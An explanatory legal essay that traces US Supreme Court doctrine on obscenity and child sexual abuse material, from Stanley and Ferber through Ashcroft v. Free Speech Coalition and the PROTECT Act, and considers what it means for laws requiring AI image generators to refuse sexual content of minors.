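# Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition and whether governments can require image generators to refuse sexual content of minors

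## Which sexual images can American law ban?

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the United States Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images of minors that involve no real child. Image generators, AI systems that make or edit pictures from text or an uploaded image, can now make photorealistic pictures of children who do not exist. Some lawmakers want to go beyond punishing people who make sexual images of this kind and require companies to build generators that refuse to produce them. How far the US Constitution lets lawmakers go depends heavily on distinctions the Court drew between 1969 and 1990, in cases about film reels, mailed brochures and printed photographs.

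The First Amendment to the Constitution forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to the states. Neither amendment restricts private companies, so a company can refuse to generate even a harmless image without violating them. But if a state orders the company to refuse, the state may have to defend that order in court.

Pictures count as speech under the First Amendment, and sexual pictures often have full protection. That can include images of adult nudity and sexual conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. A few kinds of speech fall outside the First Amendment. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a later case about age checks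 on pornography websites, listed obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. A law that restricts only these kinds of speech survives if a court can conceive of any rational basis for it.

The First Amendment also doesn't protect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images of real children. US statutes call it "child pornography". The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) that the Justice Department and several appeals courts now prefer "CSAM" because it describes more accurately what the images record.

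### Obscenity, and the exception for the home

The Court placed obscenity outside the First Amendment in *Roth v. United States* (1957) and then spent sixteen years failing to agree on what the word meant. For part of that time the justices reversed a conviction whenever five of them, each applying a separate test, thought the First Amendment protected the material. They disposed of 31 cases this way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) ended the deadlock by five votes to four. The defendant had mailed out unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books, and five of them reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. Under the majority's test a work is obscene only if all of the following hold:

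- It appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, which California's code explained as a shameful or morbid one. Jurors judge the work as a whole, from the standpoint of an average person who applies the standards of the community.
- It shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines the conduct.
- Taken as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

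The requirement about value replaced a test that three justices had proposed in 1966, under which prosecutors had to prove a work "utterly without redeeming social value". The *Miller* majority considered that burden virtually impossible to meet. The majority also let jurors judge prurient appeal and offensiveness by their own community's standards, without requiring a national standard. The same picture can therefore be obscene in one place and lawful in another, and its maker may not know whether it is obscene until a jury has ruled.

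In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. Officers with a warrant to search a house for evidence of illegal bookmaking had found three reels of film in a desk drawer and arrested the owner for possessing obscene matter. Georgia argued that the First Amendment does not cover obscenity, so the state could deal with it as it deals with other harmful things. The Court assumed that the films were obscene but reasoned that people have a right to receive information and ideas whatever their social worth. It said this right weighs more in a private home, where people also have a right to be free of government intrusion.

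Georgia gave three justifications for banning possession of obscene films at home, and governments have since offered versions of them for banning synthetic images. The first was that the ban protected the viewer's mind from corruption. The Court answered that a state may not legislate to control private thoughts. The second was that obscene films might lead to sexual crime. The justices found little evidence for this, and added that the state could no more ban possession on that ground than it could ban chemistry books because a reader might distil spirits at home. The third was that police needed a possession offence because intent to distribute is hard to prove, which the justices also rejected.

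*Stanley* left the states free to punish distribution, so a person may keep at home a film that the state may forbid anyone to sell. Later decisions have kept the exception small. In *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit quoted a 1973 description of it as an "explicitly narrow and precisely delineated privacy right".

### Why images of real children follow a different rule

Paul Ferber, who ran a Manhattan bookstore, sold an undercover officer two films that showed boys in sexual conduct. New York charged him under two laws, one limited to obscene material and one that covered any sexual performance by a child under 16. The jury acquitted him on the obscenity counts and convicted him on the others, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could punish the sale of these films without proving them obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), all nine justices agreed that it could.

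In his majority opinion, Justice Byron White first addressed the harm to the child being filmed. Legislatures and researchers had concluded that using children in pornography damages their physical, emotional and mental health, and the Court saw no reason to second-guess them. The recording does further damage because it is a permanent record of what happened to the child, and each new circulation aggravates the injury.

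White's remaining argument about harm was that stopping sales may be the only practical way for police to stop production, because producers work in secret but somebody has to advertise and sell the product. Sales also give producers a motive, and production is a crime everywhere in the country. White treated selling as an integral part of that crime, and speech that is part of a crime has long lacked protection.

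The majority weighed all this against an expressive value that it called "exceedingly modest, if not *de minimis*". A filmmaker who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger, or simulate it in a way the statute did not cover. White also pointed out that the Court had accepted content-based categories before, such as libel, so adding a new one did not break with precedent.

Ferber's lawyers argued that the obscenity test was enough, but the Court disagreed. White wrote that whether a work appeals to the average person's prurient interest has no connection to whether someone harmed a child in making it. A picture can be inoffensive by local standards, or part of a work of real merit, even if a child was harmed to make it. In CSAM cases, prosecutors therefore need not show prurient appeal or patent offensiveness, and the jury need not consider the work as a whole.

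The category is limited to laws that define the forbidden conduct, reach only visual depictions of children below a stated age, and require some guilty knowledge by the defendant. The Court also wrote that descriptions and depictions of sexual conduct keep their First Amendment protection if they are not obscene and do not reproduce a live performance. That sentence drew little notice beside the main holding, but it matters a great deal for computer images.

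The justices disagreed about whether states could ban works of serious merit. Sandra Day O'Connor thought they might be free to, since a child suffers the same psychological harm whether the community finds the photograph "edifying" or "tasteless". William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, thought banning a picture with serious artistic or scientific value would violate the First Amendment, and doubted that circulating such a picture did as much harm. The majority left the question for later cases. O'Connor's argument seems stronger given the Court's own account of the injury, but it works only where a child was photographed or filmed.

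The U.S. Supreme Court considered possession at home in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Police in Columbus, Ohio, had searched Clyde Osborne's house under a valid warrant and found four photographs of naked adolescent boys in sexually explicit poses. Osborne relied on *Stanley*, but the Court held six to three that it did not protect him. Georgia had tried to protect the viewer from his own films, whereas Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures. The Court reasoned that punishing buyers would reduce demand and therefore production. Ohio argued that the trade had gone underground since *Ferber*, which made action against producers and sellers alone much less effective. Nineteen states had already banned possession.

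The majority also reasoned that a possession ban encourages people to destroy the record of the abuse, and it cited evidence that abusers show such pictures to other children to seduce them. This last argument, unlike the others, applies no matter how the picture was made, and the government later used it again for synthetic images. Brennan, in a dissent that the *Roanoke Times* quoted, objected that the Court was so disturbed by possible exploitation in production that it would tolerate criminal penalties "for simple possession".

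By 1990, a state could ban the sale of obscenity but not its possession at home, and could ban both the sale and possession of CSAM whether or not the images were obscene.

### How courts test a law about speech

When speech falls outside the unprotected categories, the outcome of a case often depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass, and Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the *Paxton* majority, said the test works only if it is "almost always fatal in fact". Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding and requires only that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

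Two cases about children's access to online pornography show how much this choice can matter. In 2004 the Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law that made it a crime to post, for commercial purposes, material harmful to minors. It held the law probably unconstitutional because the government had not shown that filtering software that parents could install would protect children less well than the law. In 2025 pornography companies again pointed to filtering software, this time to challenge a Texas law that requires websites to check their visitors' ages. The Court upheld that law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that Texas was regulating minors' access to material that is obscene for minors, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

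Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, considered the Texas law a direct regulation of speech and would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought the law might well have passed. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the majority's reasoning, read broadly, could apply intermediate scrutiny to any law that targets unprotected speech and burdens protected speech only incidentally. It adds that nobody yet knows how courts will decide what a law targets. A refusal mandate, which is a legal duty on a developer to make a generator refuse a stated kind of content, could raise this problem because a filter aimed at illegal pictures will also block some lawful ones.

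A challenger also has to choose how much of a law to attack. If an as-applied challenge succeeds, the state cannot enforce the law on one set of facts, but the law remains in force elsewhere. In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a therapist who contested Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her talk therapy. The law professor Boso notes in a commentary, also titled *Chiles v. Salazar*, that the ban on other such practices remained intact. A facial challenge attacks the whole law, and if it succeeds, the state cannot enforce the law against anyone.

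Overbreadth is a common ground for a facial challenge to a speech law. Normally, a person whom the state may lawfully punish cannot avoid punishment by arguing that the same law would be unfair to somebody else. Speech cases are an exception because people with a right to speak may keep quiet for fear of prosecution. A court will therefore strike down a law that bans a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately ban. New York's highest court had worried that the statute in *Ferber* would catch medical textbooks and pictures in *National Geographic*. The Supreme Court thought such cases were a "tiny fraction" of the statute's reach, too few to make it substantially overbroad, and left them for later courts to handle one at a time.

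A state court can also save an overly broad law by reading it narrowly. As written, Ohio's possession statute covered any "state of nudity", including innocent photographs, although nudity alone is protected expression. The Ohio Supreme Court limited the statute to lewd exhibition or a graphic focus on the genitals, and required proof of at least recklessness. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute with those limits, but the defendant, Osborne, won a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that it had to find lewdness.

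### Three kinds of image

Whether *Ferber*'s reasons apply to a picture depends on how it was made. They all apply when a camera recorded the abuse of a real child, because the child was harmed to make the picture, the picture is a lasting record of the abuse, and selling it rewards the producer. Governments may ban making, selling and possessing such an image.

A morphed image is altered or generated so that an identifiable real child appears in a sexual scene. Nudification software, which makes a real person in an existing picture appear nude or in a sexual scene, can produce one from an ordinary school photograph. There may have been no abuse in front of a camera, which weakens the argument for a ban based on harm during production, but a real child still has to live with the picture's circulation. The 2002 Court said that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are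 closer to those in *Ferber*. It did not rule on them because, as the Seventh Circuit recounts, the challengers had not challenged that part of the statute.

A fully synthetic image, whether drawn, rendered on a computer or generated with AI, depicts no real, identifiable child; the 2002 Court called such images "virtual". Its production could not have harmed a child, and it records no abuse. If the image is obscene, a state can ban its distribution under *Miller*. If it is not, *Ferber* itself leaves it protected, and the 2002 ruling held Congress to that limit. But the Seventh Circuit describes AI images of virtual children as "virtually indistinguishable" from images of actual abuse, so a viewer may have no way to tell which rule applies.

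Refusal, meaning any built-in measure by which a generator declines a request or blocks its result, can happen at several stages. Before training, the developer, who trains or releases the model, can remove CSAM from the training images, and can also remove all sexual images or all images of children. When a request arrives, the operator, who runs the service, can check the text and any uploaded photograph and decline before the model generates anything. After the model generates an image, another program can check it and withhold it from the user. A check on the text can misjudge what the image will show, and a check on the finished image has to estimate the age of a person who may not exist. Removing training images avoids both problems but can also make the model less capable at lawful work. It also affects what an open-weight model can do, meaning one whose trained parameters people can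 download and run on their own computers without an operator. Checks on requests and outputs work on a downloaded copy only if the person running it keeps them in place.

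## What did the Supreme Court decide in 2002, and why?

Until 1996, the federal law against CSAM applied only to images of real children. The original 1977 statute protected children under 16, and it banned distribution only if the material was obscene and distributed for profit. *The Free Speech Coalition v. Janet Reno* (Molloy, 1999), the appeals court opinion that the Supreme Court later reviewed, notes that prosecutors had won only one conviction under the statute's ban on production. After *Ferber*, Congress removed the obscenity and profit requirements and raised the age to 18. After *Osborne*, it made possession a crime too.

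By the mid-1990s Congress was worried about computer graphics. Its Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 kept the ban on images of real children and added more kinds of picture to the legal definition of "child pornography":

- The "appears to be" clause covered any sexually explicit picture of someone who was, or appeared to be, a minor.
- A separate clause covered morphed images of identifiable minors.
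- The "conveys the impression" clause covered any sexually explicit picture that somebody advertised, described or distributed in a way that conveyed the impression that it showed a minor.

A minor was anyone under 18, and the sexual conduct could be real or simulated. The penalties were the same whether or not a real child was involved. Distributing, selling or receiving a banned picture carried up to 15 years in prison, or 5 to 30 years for someone with a similar earlier conviction. Possession carried up to 5 years, or 2 to 10 for a repeat offender.

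Congress attached 13 findings to explain the Act. Several refer to images that an unsuspecting viewer could hardly tell from photographs of real children. Neither disputed clause is limited to such images, and the justices later disagreed about whether to read that limit into the law.

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for California's adult entertainment industry, sued before prosecutors had charged any of its members. It said its members used no minors but had held back some works for fear that the new definition covered them. Three others joined the suit: Bold Type, which published a book about nudism; Jim Gingerich, a painter of nudes; and Ron Raffaelli, a photographer of erotic images. The plaintiffs brought a facial challenge to two clauses of the definition but did not challenge a third, on morphed images.

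Judge Samuel Conti ruled against the challengers in 1997. He thought Congress had aimed the Act at the images' effects on children rather than at any idea, so he classed it as content-neutral and applied a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. He also thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone would treat a sexual adaptation of *Romeo and Juliet* as contraband. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in December 1999 by two votes to one. Judge Molloy, writing for the majority, reasoned that a law banning a type of picture because of what it shows is content-based, and he found no compelling interest in banning pictures that involve no real child. Judge Warren Ferguson dissented. He thought synthetic images had so little value that the First Amendment should not protect them, just as it does not protect real CSAM. By 2001 four other appeals courts had upheld the Act, so its validity depended on where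 prosecutors brought a case. The Supreme Court heard the case that October and ruled on April 16, 2002.

### Neither obscenity nor CSAM

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Stevens, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer. He said the main question was whether Congress could ban a large body of speech that was neither obscene under *Miller* nor CSAM under *Ferber*. FindLaw, a legal publisher, reproduces the majority opinion and the three separate opinions.

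Kennedy first considered *Miller*'s three-part obscenity test. Under the 1996 Act, a prosecutor did not have to prove any part of that test. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002), pictures of apparent 17-year-olds do not offend community standards in every case. Kennedy was willing to assume that apparent age affects whether a picture is offensive, so that a picture of young children might be obscene when a similar picture of adults would not be. That assumption matters in practice because it means obscenity law can cover many of the worst synthetic images without the 1996 Act.

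Kennedy stressed that the Act had no exception for serious work. The Act defined minors as people under 18, although 48 states let 16-year-olds marry with a parent's consent, and in 39 states the age of consent was 16 or lower. Teenage sexuality is also an old subject in art. Juliet is 13, and filmmakers have adapted her story at least 40 times. *Traffic*, nominated for Best Picture the year before the ruling, follows a 16-year-old whose addiction leads her to trade sex for drugs. *American Beauty*, which won the award the year before that, also has a plot involving teenagers and sex. *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child* (Cohen, 2003), an analysis written for Congress, quotes another of Kennedy's examples, a picture in a psychology manual.

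Kennedy objected that a single graphic scene could send the owner of such a film to prison without any court considering the merit of the rest, whereas *Miller* requires a jury to judge the work as a whole. He did not say that these films broke the law.

The government's main answer was that *Ferber* already allowed the ban. Its brief to the Court, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (Underwood, Schiffer and colleagues), argued that the reasons for denying protection to CSAM also apply to realistic synthetic images: the interest in protecting children is compelling, the images are closely tied to abuse, and they have almost no value. On this view, the *Ferber* Court did not address computer images because nobody could yet make convincing ones.

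Kennedy replied that *Ferber* depended on how a picture was made, not on what it showed. The harms in that case began with the abuse of a real child, whereas a picture of a child who does not exist "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". He also read *Osborne* as a decision about the children in the photographs, although the Court had mentioned in that case that abusers show such pictures to other children.

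Kennedy and the government also disagreed about White's suggestion that filmmakers could use young-looking adults or simulation. Government lawyers said White was merely describing one option under New York law. Kennedy treated the suggestion as one reason for the earlier holding. New York could ban material made with actual children while suppressing little expression because substitutes stayed legal, and Congress had now made the substitutes criminal. Kennedy's reading seems the better one, since White had mentioned the substitutes to show how little New York's law would suppress. In *Cyberspace Cases Force Court to Reexamine Basic Assumptions of Obscenity*, a Cato Institute commentary, Corn-Revere (2002) took the ruling to reaffirm the traditional view that CSAM is illegal because its producers abuse actual children.

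The legal rule does not depend on technology, but it assumes that producing a picture of a nonexistent child has no victims, which may depend on how the picture is made. Kennedy could safely say this in 2002, when such pictures came from artists, animators or adult performers. An AI generator learns from large collections of real pictures, and if those include CSAM, the premise is open to dispute.

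### The government's four arguments

The government also argued that synthetic images endanger children who do not appear in them. Congress had found that abusers show sexual pictures of children to other children to persuade them that such conduct is normal. Victor Cline, a psychologist, told senators that about a third of the molesters in his practice had used CSAM this way. Congress relied on Cline and other witnesses who expected computer-made images to work just as well. Underwood and colleagues pointed out that even the student article the Ninth Circuit had cited against the government described this as easy to infer.

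Kennedy did not contest that offenders could use virtual child pornography to seduce children, but he answered that cartoons, video games and candy can also serve immoral purposes, and nobody would ban them for that. The state may punish the abuse itself and adults who give unsuitable material to children, but it may not keep material from every adult because some will misuse it.

The government's lawyers made a better comparison than candy when they argued that states ban tools burglars commonly use, so Congress could ban a common tool of child abuse. Whether a picture is more like candy or a lock pick depends on how much lawful use people have for it, so the films matter to this argument too. Kennedy's answer would apply equally to a synthetic image that nobody could tell from a photograph.

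Another argument was that such images whet offenders' appetites and so lead to abuse. Clinicians and investigators told Congress that this was common among the offenders they dealt with. But such witnesses mostly meet people who have already offended, so their testimony cannot show how often a viewer goes on to commit abuse. One specialist the government quoted wrote that some people collect the material but never act on their fantasies. Underwood and colleagues conceded that restricting speech because it might incite crime ordinarily raises serious First Amendment concerns, and said the Act could stand without this argument.

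Kennedy relied on *Stanley* for the principle that a government may not legislate to control private thoughts. He added that the mere tendency of speech to encourage crime is not enough reason to ban it. Cohen quotes him as saying the government would need "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" before it could prohibit speech because it may encourage pedophiles to break the law.

The government argued that collectors swap synthetic images for real ones, which helps sustain the market for CSAM. Kennedy found this "somewhat implausible". If the two were indistinguishable, he reasoned, the legal images would drive out the illegal ones, since few producers would risk prosecution by abusing children when a computer image would do. By this reasoning, better technology strengthens his argument, because a closer substitute gives producers more reason to switch.

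But the reasoning assumes that people abuse children to get pictures they can sell. The government cited a House report finding that many distributors give away or trade the material with no commercial motive. Someone who records abuse he would have committed anyway has no reason to stop when synthetic images become available. This also weakens the government's case, because banning synthetic images would not prevent that abuse either. Neither Kennedy nor the government cited figures on whether synthetic images displaced real ones or increased demand for them, so both were making predictions.

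The government's argument about proof depends most on technology. If experts cannot tell a photograph from a computer image, a defendant can always say that the child may not exist, and the prosecution has to prove otherwise beyond a reasonable doubt. Defendants had already tried this. In a case that the Fifth Circuit decided in 1995, a man named Kimbrough argued that the government had to prove that each picture showed an actual minor. Prosecutors defeated the argument partly by producing some of the magazines from which the pictures had been scanned. A Justice Department official warned senators that old magazines would become less useful once the pictures in new cases no longer predated imaging software. In a later trial, the government's own computer expert conceded under cross-examination that no one could know whether the person in a picture existed. Still, the government could not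 cite any acquittal based on this defense.

Kennedy wrote that the government's argument "turns the First Amendment upside down". A government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech, and lawful speech does not lose its protection because it resembles unlawful speech. He did not need to decide whether experts could tell real images from computer-generated ones, so his answer does not fail just because AI images have become more convincing. But he also relied on an older principle, that leaving some unprotected speech unpunished is better than silencing protected speech. That principle would be harder to defend if juries stopped convicting in CSAM cases altogether, because much more unprotected speech would go unpunished.

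### Why the affirmative defence did not save the Act

As a fallback, the government presented the Act as a rule about the burden of proof. The Act provided affirmative defences, which are sets of facts that a defendant must prove to escape conviction. Someone charged with distributing, selling or receiving a picture could escape conviction by proving that every performer was a real adult and that he had not marketed the picture as showing minors. Someone charged with possession had only a much narrower defence, which required him to have fewer than three images and to have promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

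Kennedy saw serious constitutional difficulties in making a speaker prove, under threat of a felony conviction, that his speech was lawful. A person who had not made the picture might be unable to identify the performers or even show that they existed. The Act also applied to material from before 1996, whose producers might not have kept the necessary records. If prosecutors found it hard to prove a picture's origin, an innocent owner would find it at least as hard.

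Justice Kennedy did not decide whether a defence could ever save such a law, because the defence in this one had gaps. A producer who proved that his whole cast was adult could be acquitted of distributing a film and still go to prison for possessing it. The defence also gave no help to people who had made their images on a computer, who could be convicted even if they proved that no child had taken part.

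The majority struck down the "conveys the impression" clause for a separate reason. The government considered it similar to the other clause and useful in borderline cases, where the marketing might help a jury decide. Kennedy objected that the clause had little to do with what the picture showed. A film with no sexual scenes involving minors could count as "child pornography" because its title and trailer suggested such scenes. Once a seller had described a film that way, anyone who later possessed it was breaking the law, even if they knew the description was false.

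The Court had long allowed juries to consider how a seller promoted a work when deciding whether it was obscene, but it held that this did not justify punishing later owners who had nothing to do with the promotion. Kennedy noted that Congress's findings discussed pictures that look like CSAM at length but identified no harm from pictures that were merely mislabelled. This part of the decision did not depend on whether computers can make pictures. Because the Court found both clauses overbroad, it did not rule on whether they were also too vague.

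### The separate opinions

Six justices voted to strike down the "appears to be" clause in full, and three would have kept it for fully synthetic images. The justices voted seven to two against applying that clause to images of adult actors who look like minors, and seven to two against the "conveys the impression" clause.

Clarence Thomas cast the sixth vote for striking down the "appears to be" clause. He thought the government's most persuasive argument was that prosecutors would struggle to prove that the children in an image were real, and he rejected it only because no defendant had yet been acquitted on that ground. He wrote that technology might one day make this impossible to prove, so that the laws against real CSAM could not be enforced. If that happened, he would let the government regulate synthetic images through a law with a suitable defence "or some other narrowly drawn restriction".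 Kennedy already had a majority without Thomas, so Thomas's view about future technology is not part of the holding.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Sandra Day O'Connor (2002) joined the majority in rejecting the "conveys the impression" clause and the ban on adult actors who look young, but she would have upheld the ban on fully synthetic images. She agreed that *Ferber* does not put synthetic images outside the First Amendment, and that their connection to abuse is too weak to justify excluding them. But a government can restrict even protected speech if its law passes strict scrutiny, and she thought this ban did. She pointed to *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a computer-animated film from 2001, as a sign of how quickly graphics were improving, and said that Congress need not wait for harm before it legislates.

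O'Connor would have kept the ban narrow by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from". That reading excludes cartoons and statues, which she agreed could not plausibly serve to seduce a child. She also pointed out that the challengers had not offered a single example of a wholly computer-generated work that fell within the clause and had serious value. The films that Kennedy discussed all used live actors.

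O'Connor's criticism was fair in 2002, and it leaves the majority's finding of overbreadth less secure for synthetic images than for films with young-looking adults. A challenger could answer it more easily now, because a director who wants to make a serious film about abuse can generate a realistic scene without actors, the kind of work O'Connor said was missing.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, and Antonin Scalia joined him except for a paragraph on legislative history. Rehnquist would have upheld the whole Act by reading it narrowly. He read "simulated" conduct to mean hard-core material made to look genuine, not a suggestive scene in an ordinary film. He noted that *Traffic* and *American Beauty* had won Academy Awards while the Act was in force, so it had evidently not deterred filmmakers. He would also have limited the "conveys the impression" clause to people who pander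 material as CSAM, and he would have deferred to Congress's prediction that technology would soon make the laws against real CSAM nearly impossible to enforce.

Rehnquist's reading would have removed many of the applications that worried Kennedy. But he relied heavily on the findings and committee reports, while the clause itself covered "any visual depiction" that appeared to show a minor. A filmmaker who read the statute would have had to trust prosecutors and judges to limit it. The success of two well-known films is weak evidence that less prominent artists weren't holding works back, and the Coalition had told the courts that its members were withholding some of their work.

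### What the Court left open

The Court did not rule on whether the First Amendment allows the ban on morphed images, and the ban stayed in force. Kennedy remarked that these images affect real children, which suggests he saw a stronger case for banning them.

The Court did not say what evidence would establish a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse. Better research on offenders might provide it, and the government could then renew its argument that such images encourage abuse, with more than clinical testimony to support it. Greater realism would not be enough by itself, because an image may be indistinguishable from a photograph without making its viewer any more likely to harm a child.

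Thomas read the majority's discussion of the defence as implicitly accepting that some regulation of synthetic images might be constitutional. Cohen, writing while Congress was debating a replacement for the Act, was more cautious. The only route the Court had explicitly left open was a ban with a broader defence, and it had left that open only by declining to rule on it. Extending the defence to possession and to computer images would fill the gaps Kennedy identified, but Cohen doubted that this would be enough, because a defendant who cannot prove where a picture came from cannot really use the defence.

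AI makes this problem worse for defendants who download images than for those who generate them, because downloaders usually have only the file, while someone who generates an image may have a record of making it. As experts become less able to tell real images from synthetic ones, prosecutors have more reason to want the burden of proof shifted to the defendant, and an innocent downloader has less chance of meeting it. Obscenity law avoids this problem because a jury can find a picture obscene without knowing whether the child exists. Congress relied mainly on obscenity when it replaced the Act in 2003.

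## What did Congress ban after 2002, and what does the obscenity requirement do?

On April 30, 2003, about a year after the ruling, Congress's PROTECT Act (Prosecutorial Remedies and Other Tools to end the Exploitation of Children Today) replaced the clauses that the Court had struck down. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a brief for a man convicted under the Act, quote a Senate committee as writing that the bill was "not designed to challenge that decision in any way".

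Lawmakers were mainly trying to solve a problem of proof. The U.S. Senate committee's report cited an earlier finding that people could alter photographs on a computer until prosecutors could no longer prove that a real child had been involved. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008), quoted Congress's finding of "no substantial evidence" that the images then in circulation came from anything but the abuse of real children, because virtual imaging cost too much. Image generators have removed that cost. Congress wrote the law largely to defeat the defense that no real child was involved, but it now applies to many images for which that defense is true.

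Four parts of the Act matter for synthetic images, and they differ mainly in what a prosecutor has to prove. The section numbers refer to title 18 of the US Code.

| Provision | What it covers | Must the image be obscene? | Must a real child exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity offence, § 1466A(a)(1) and (b)(1) | Any picture of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including a drawing | Yes | No |
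| Serious-value offence, § 1466A(a)(2) and (b)(2) | Pictures of certain graphic acts by someone who is, or appears to be, a minor | No, but it must lack serious value | No |
| "Indistinguishable" clause, § 2256(8)(B) | Computer images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor, but not drawings | No | No, but a defendant can escape by proving that nobody used one |
| Pandering offence, § 2252A(a)(3)(B) | Offers of illegal images and requests for them | Yes, unless the speaker presents the child as real | No |

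### The two offences in § 1466A

The obscenity offence, in the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, matters most for AI images because the minor need not "actually exist" and the picture need not resemble a photograph. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly produced, distributed, received or possessed a picture of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, and that the picture is obscene. Congress listed drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings as examples and included computer-generated images in the definition, so it did not have to amend the section when image generators arrived.

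The conduct must be sexual as well as explicit. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* lists real or simulated sexual acts and "lascivious exhibition" of intimate parts of the body, but not nudity alone.

Federal law also requires some link to interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show. Sending a picture over the internet is enough, and so is making one with materials that crossed a state line. A person who runs an open-weight model at home, on a computer shipped from another state, could fall within the section even if the picture never leaves the house. Whether the Constitution allows a conviction in that situation depends on how far *Stanley*'s protection for the home extends.

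The serious-value offence uses only one of *Miller*'s three requirements, that the picture lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A prosecutor does not have to show that the picture appeals to a prurient interest or is patently offensive, so jurors do not apply community standards. The offence covers a shorter list of acts than the obscenity offence, and the picture must show the act graphically. Congress also left out *Miller*'s phrase "taken as a whole", so a prosecutor could argue that jurors should judge one picture apart from the book it came from. Congress kept the words "appears to be", which the Court had struck down the year before in a different clause.

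Christopher Handley's case tested this offence. In May 2006 customs officers intercepted a package from Japan addressed to him in Glenwood, Iowa. It held seven books of comics with drawings of minors in sexual scenes, according to a government release reproduced in Anime News Network's *Glenwood Iowa Man Sentenced to Six Month Imprisonment* (2010). Prosecutors charged him with receiving, possessing and mailing obscene material, and none of the charges alleged that he had images of real children. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), Judge James Gritzner of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa held the serious-value offence overbroad because it did not require the rest of the *Miller* test, but he let the obscenity charges go ahead.

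That October, the U.S. Department of Justice (2008) told the Speaker of the House that the Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government appeals, would not appeal the ruling against the provision. In May 2009 Handley pleaded guilty to one count of possession under the obscenity offence (U.S. Department of Justice, 2009), and a judge later sentenced him to six months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no appeals court considered whether he had a right to keep the books at home.

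A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the serious-value offence is still in the Code. The best defence of that offence is that a graphic picture of these acts with no serious value will nearly always be prurient and offensive as well, so the ban covers little protected speech. That may well be true, but a prosecutor who is confident of it can charge the obscenity offence instead and let the jury decide. This makes it hard to justify an offence that doesn't require proof of prurience and offensiveness. Gritzner's reasoning also follows from the 2002 decision.

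Handley's short sentence depended partly on the charge he pleaded guilty to. Congress tied the penalties in § 1466A to those for CSAM. Receiving or distributing an obscene drawing carries 5 to 20 years in prison, or 15 to 40 for someone with certain earlier convictions. Possessing the same drawing carries no minimum for a first offender. Anyone who downloads a picture and keeps it has both received and possessed it, so whether the five-year minimum applies can depend on which charge the prosecutor chooses.

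### Pictures that pass for photographs

Congress also rewrote the definition of "child pornography" for realistic images. It now covers a digital or computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. It excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Justice O'Connor had proposed almost this reading in her separate opinion. Simulated intercourse now counts only if the depiction is lascivious and involves nudity, which leaves out most of what appears in ordinary films.

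Prosecutors using this clause do not have to prove obscenity. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* noted that the Act would therefore ban some material that is not obscene, as the 1996 law had.

In return, Congress gave defendants a broader affirmative defence. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, they can escape conviction by proving that everyone in the picture was an adult or that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. The defence now covers possession and images made entirely on a computer, the two gaps Justice Kennedy had identified. Defendants must give notice of the defence at least 14 days before trial and describe any expert evidence they will use, or they normally lose it. They cannot defend a morphed image by arguing that no minor took part in making it.

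The Senate committee called this an "absolute defense", but that is accurate only for defendants who can get the evidence, and people who merely downloaded a picture still rarely can.

The Supreme Court has never ruled whether this combination is constitutional. Kennedy declined to say whether a complete defence would make such a law valid, and his objection to making speakers prove their innocence still applies. Prosecutors can avoid the issue by charging obscenity instead.

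A less noticed provision is based on Kennedy's point that a state may punish adults who give unsuitable material to children. Congress made it a crime to give a minor an image, even a fully synthetic one, that shows or appears to show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, in order to persuade the recipient to take part in something illegal. Because the offence depends on what the adult does with the image, the provision leaves other adults free to see the same image and avoids most of the problem that led the Court to strike down the 1996 ban.

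### Offers and requests

The pandering offence replaced the "conveys the impression" clause. It applies to anyone who knowingly advertises, promotes, presents, distributes or solicits material in a way that reflects a belief, or is meant to make someone else believe, that it contains either an obscene picture of a minor, real or not, or any sexually explicit picture of an actual minor.

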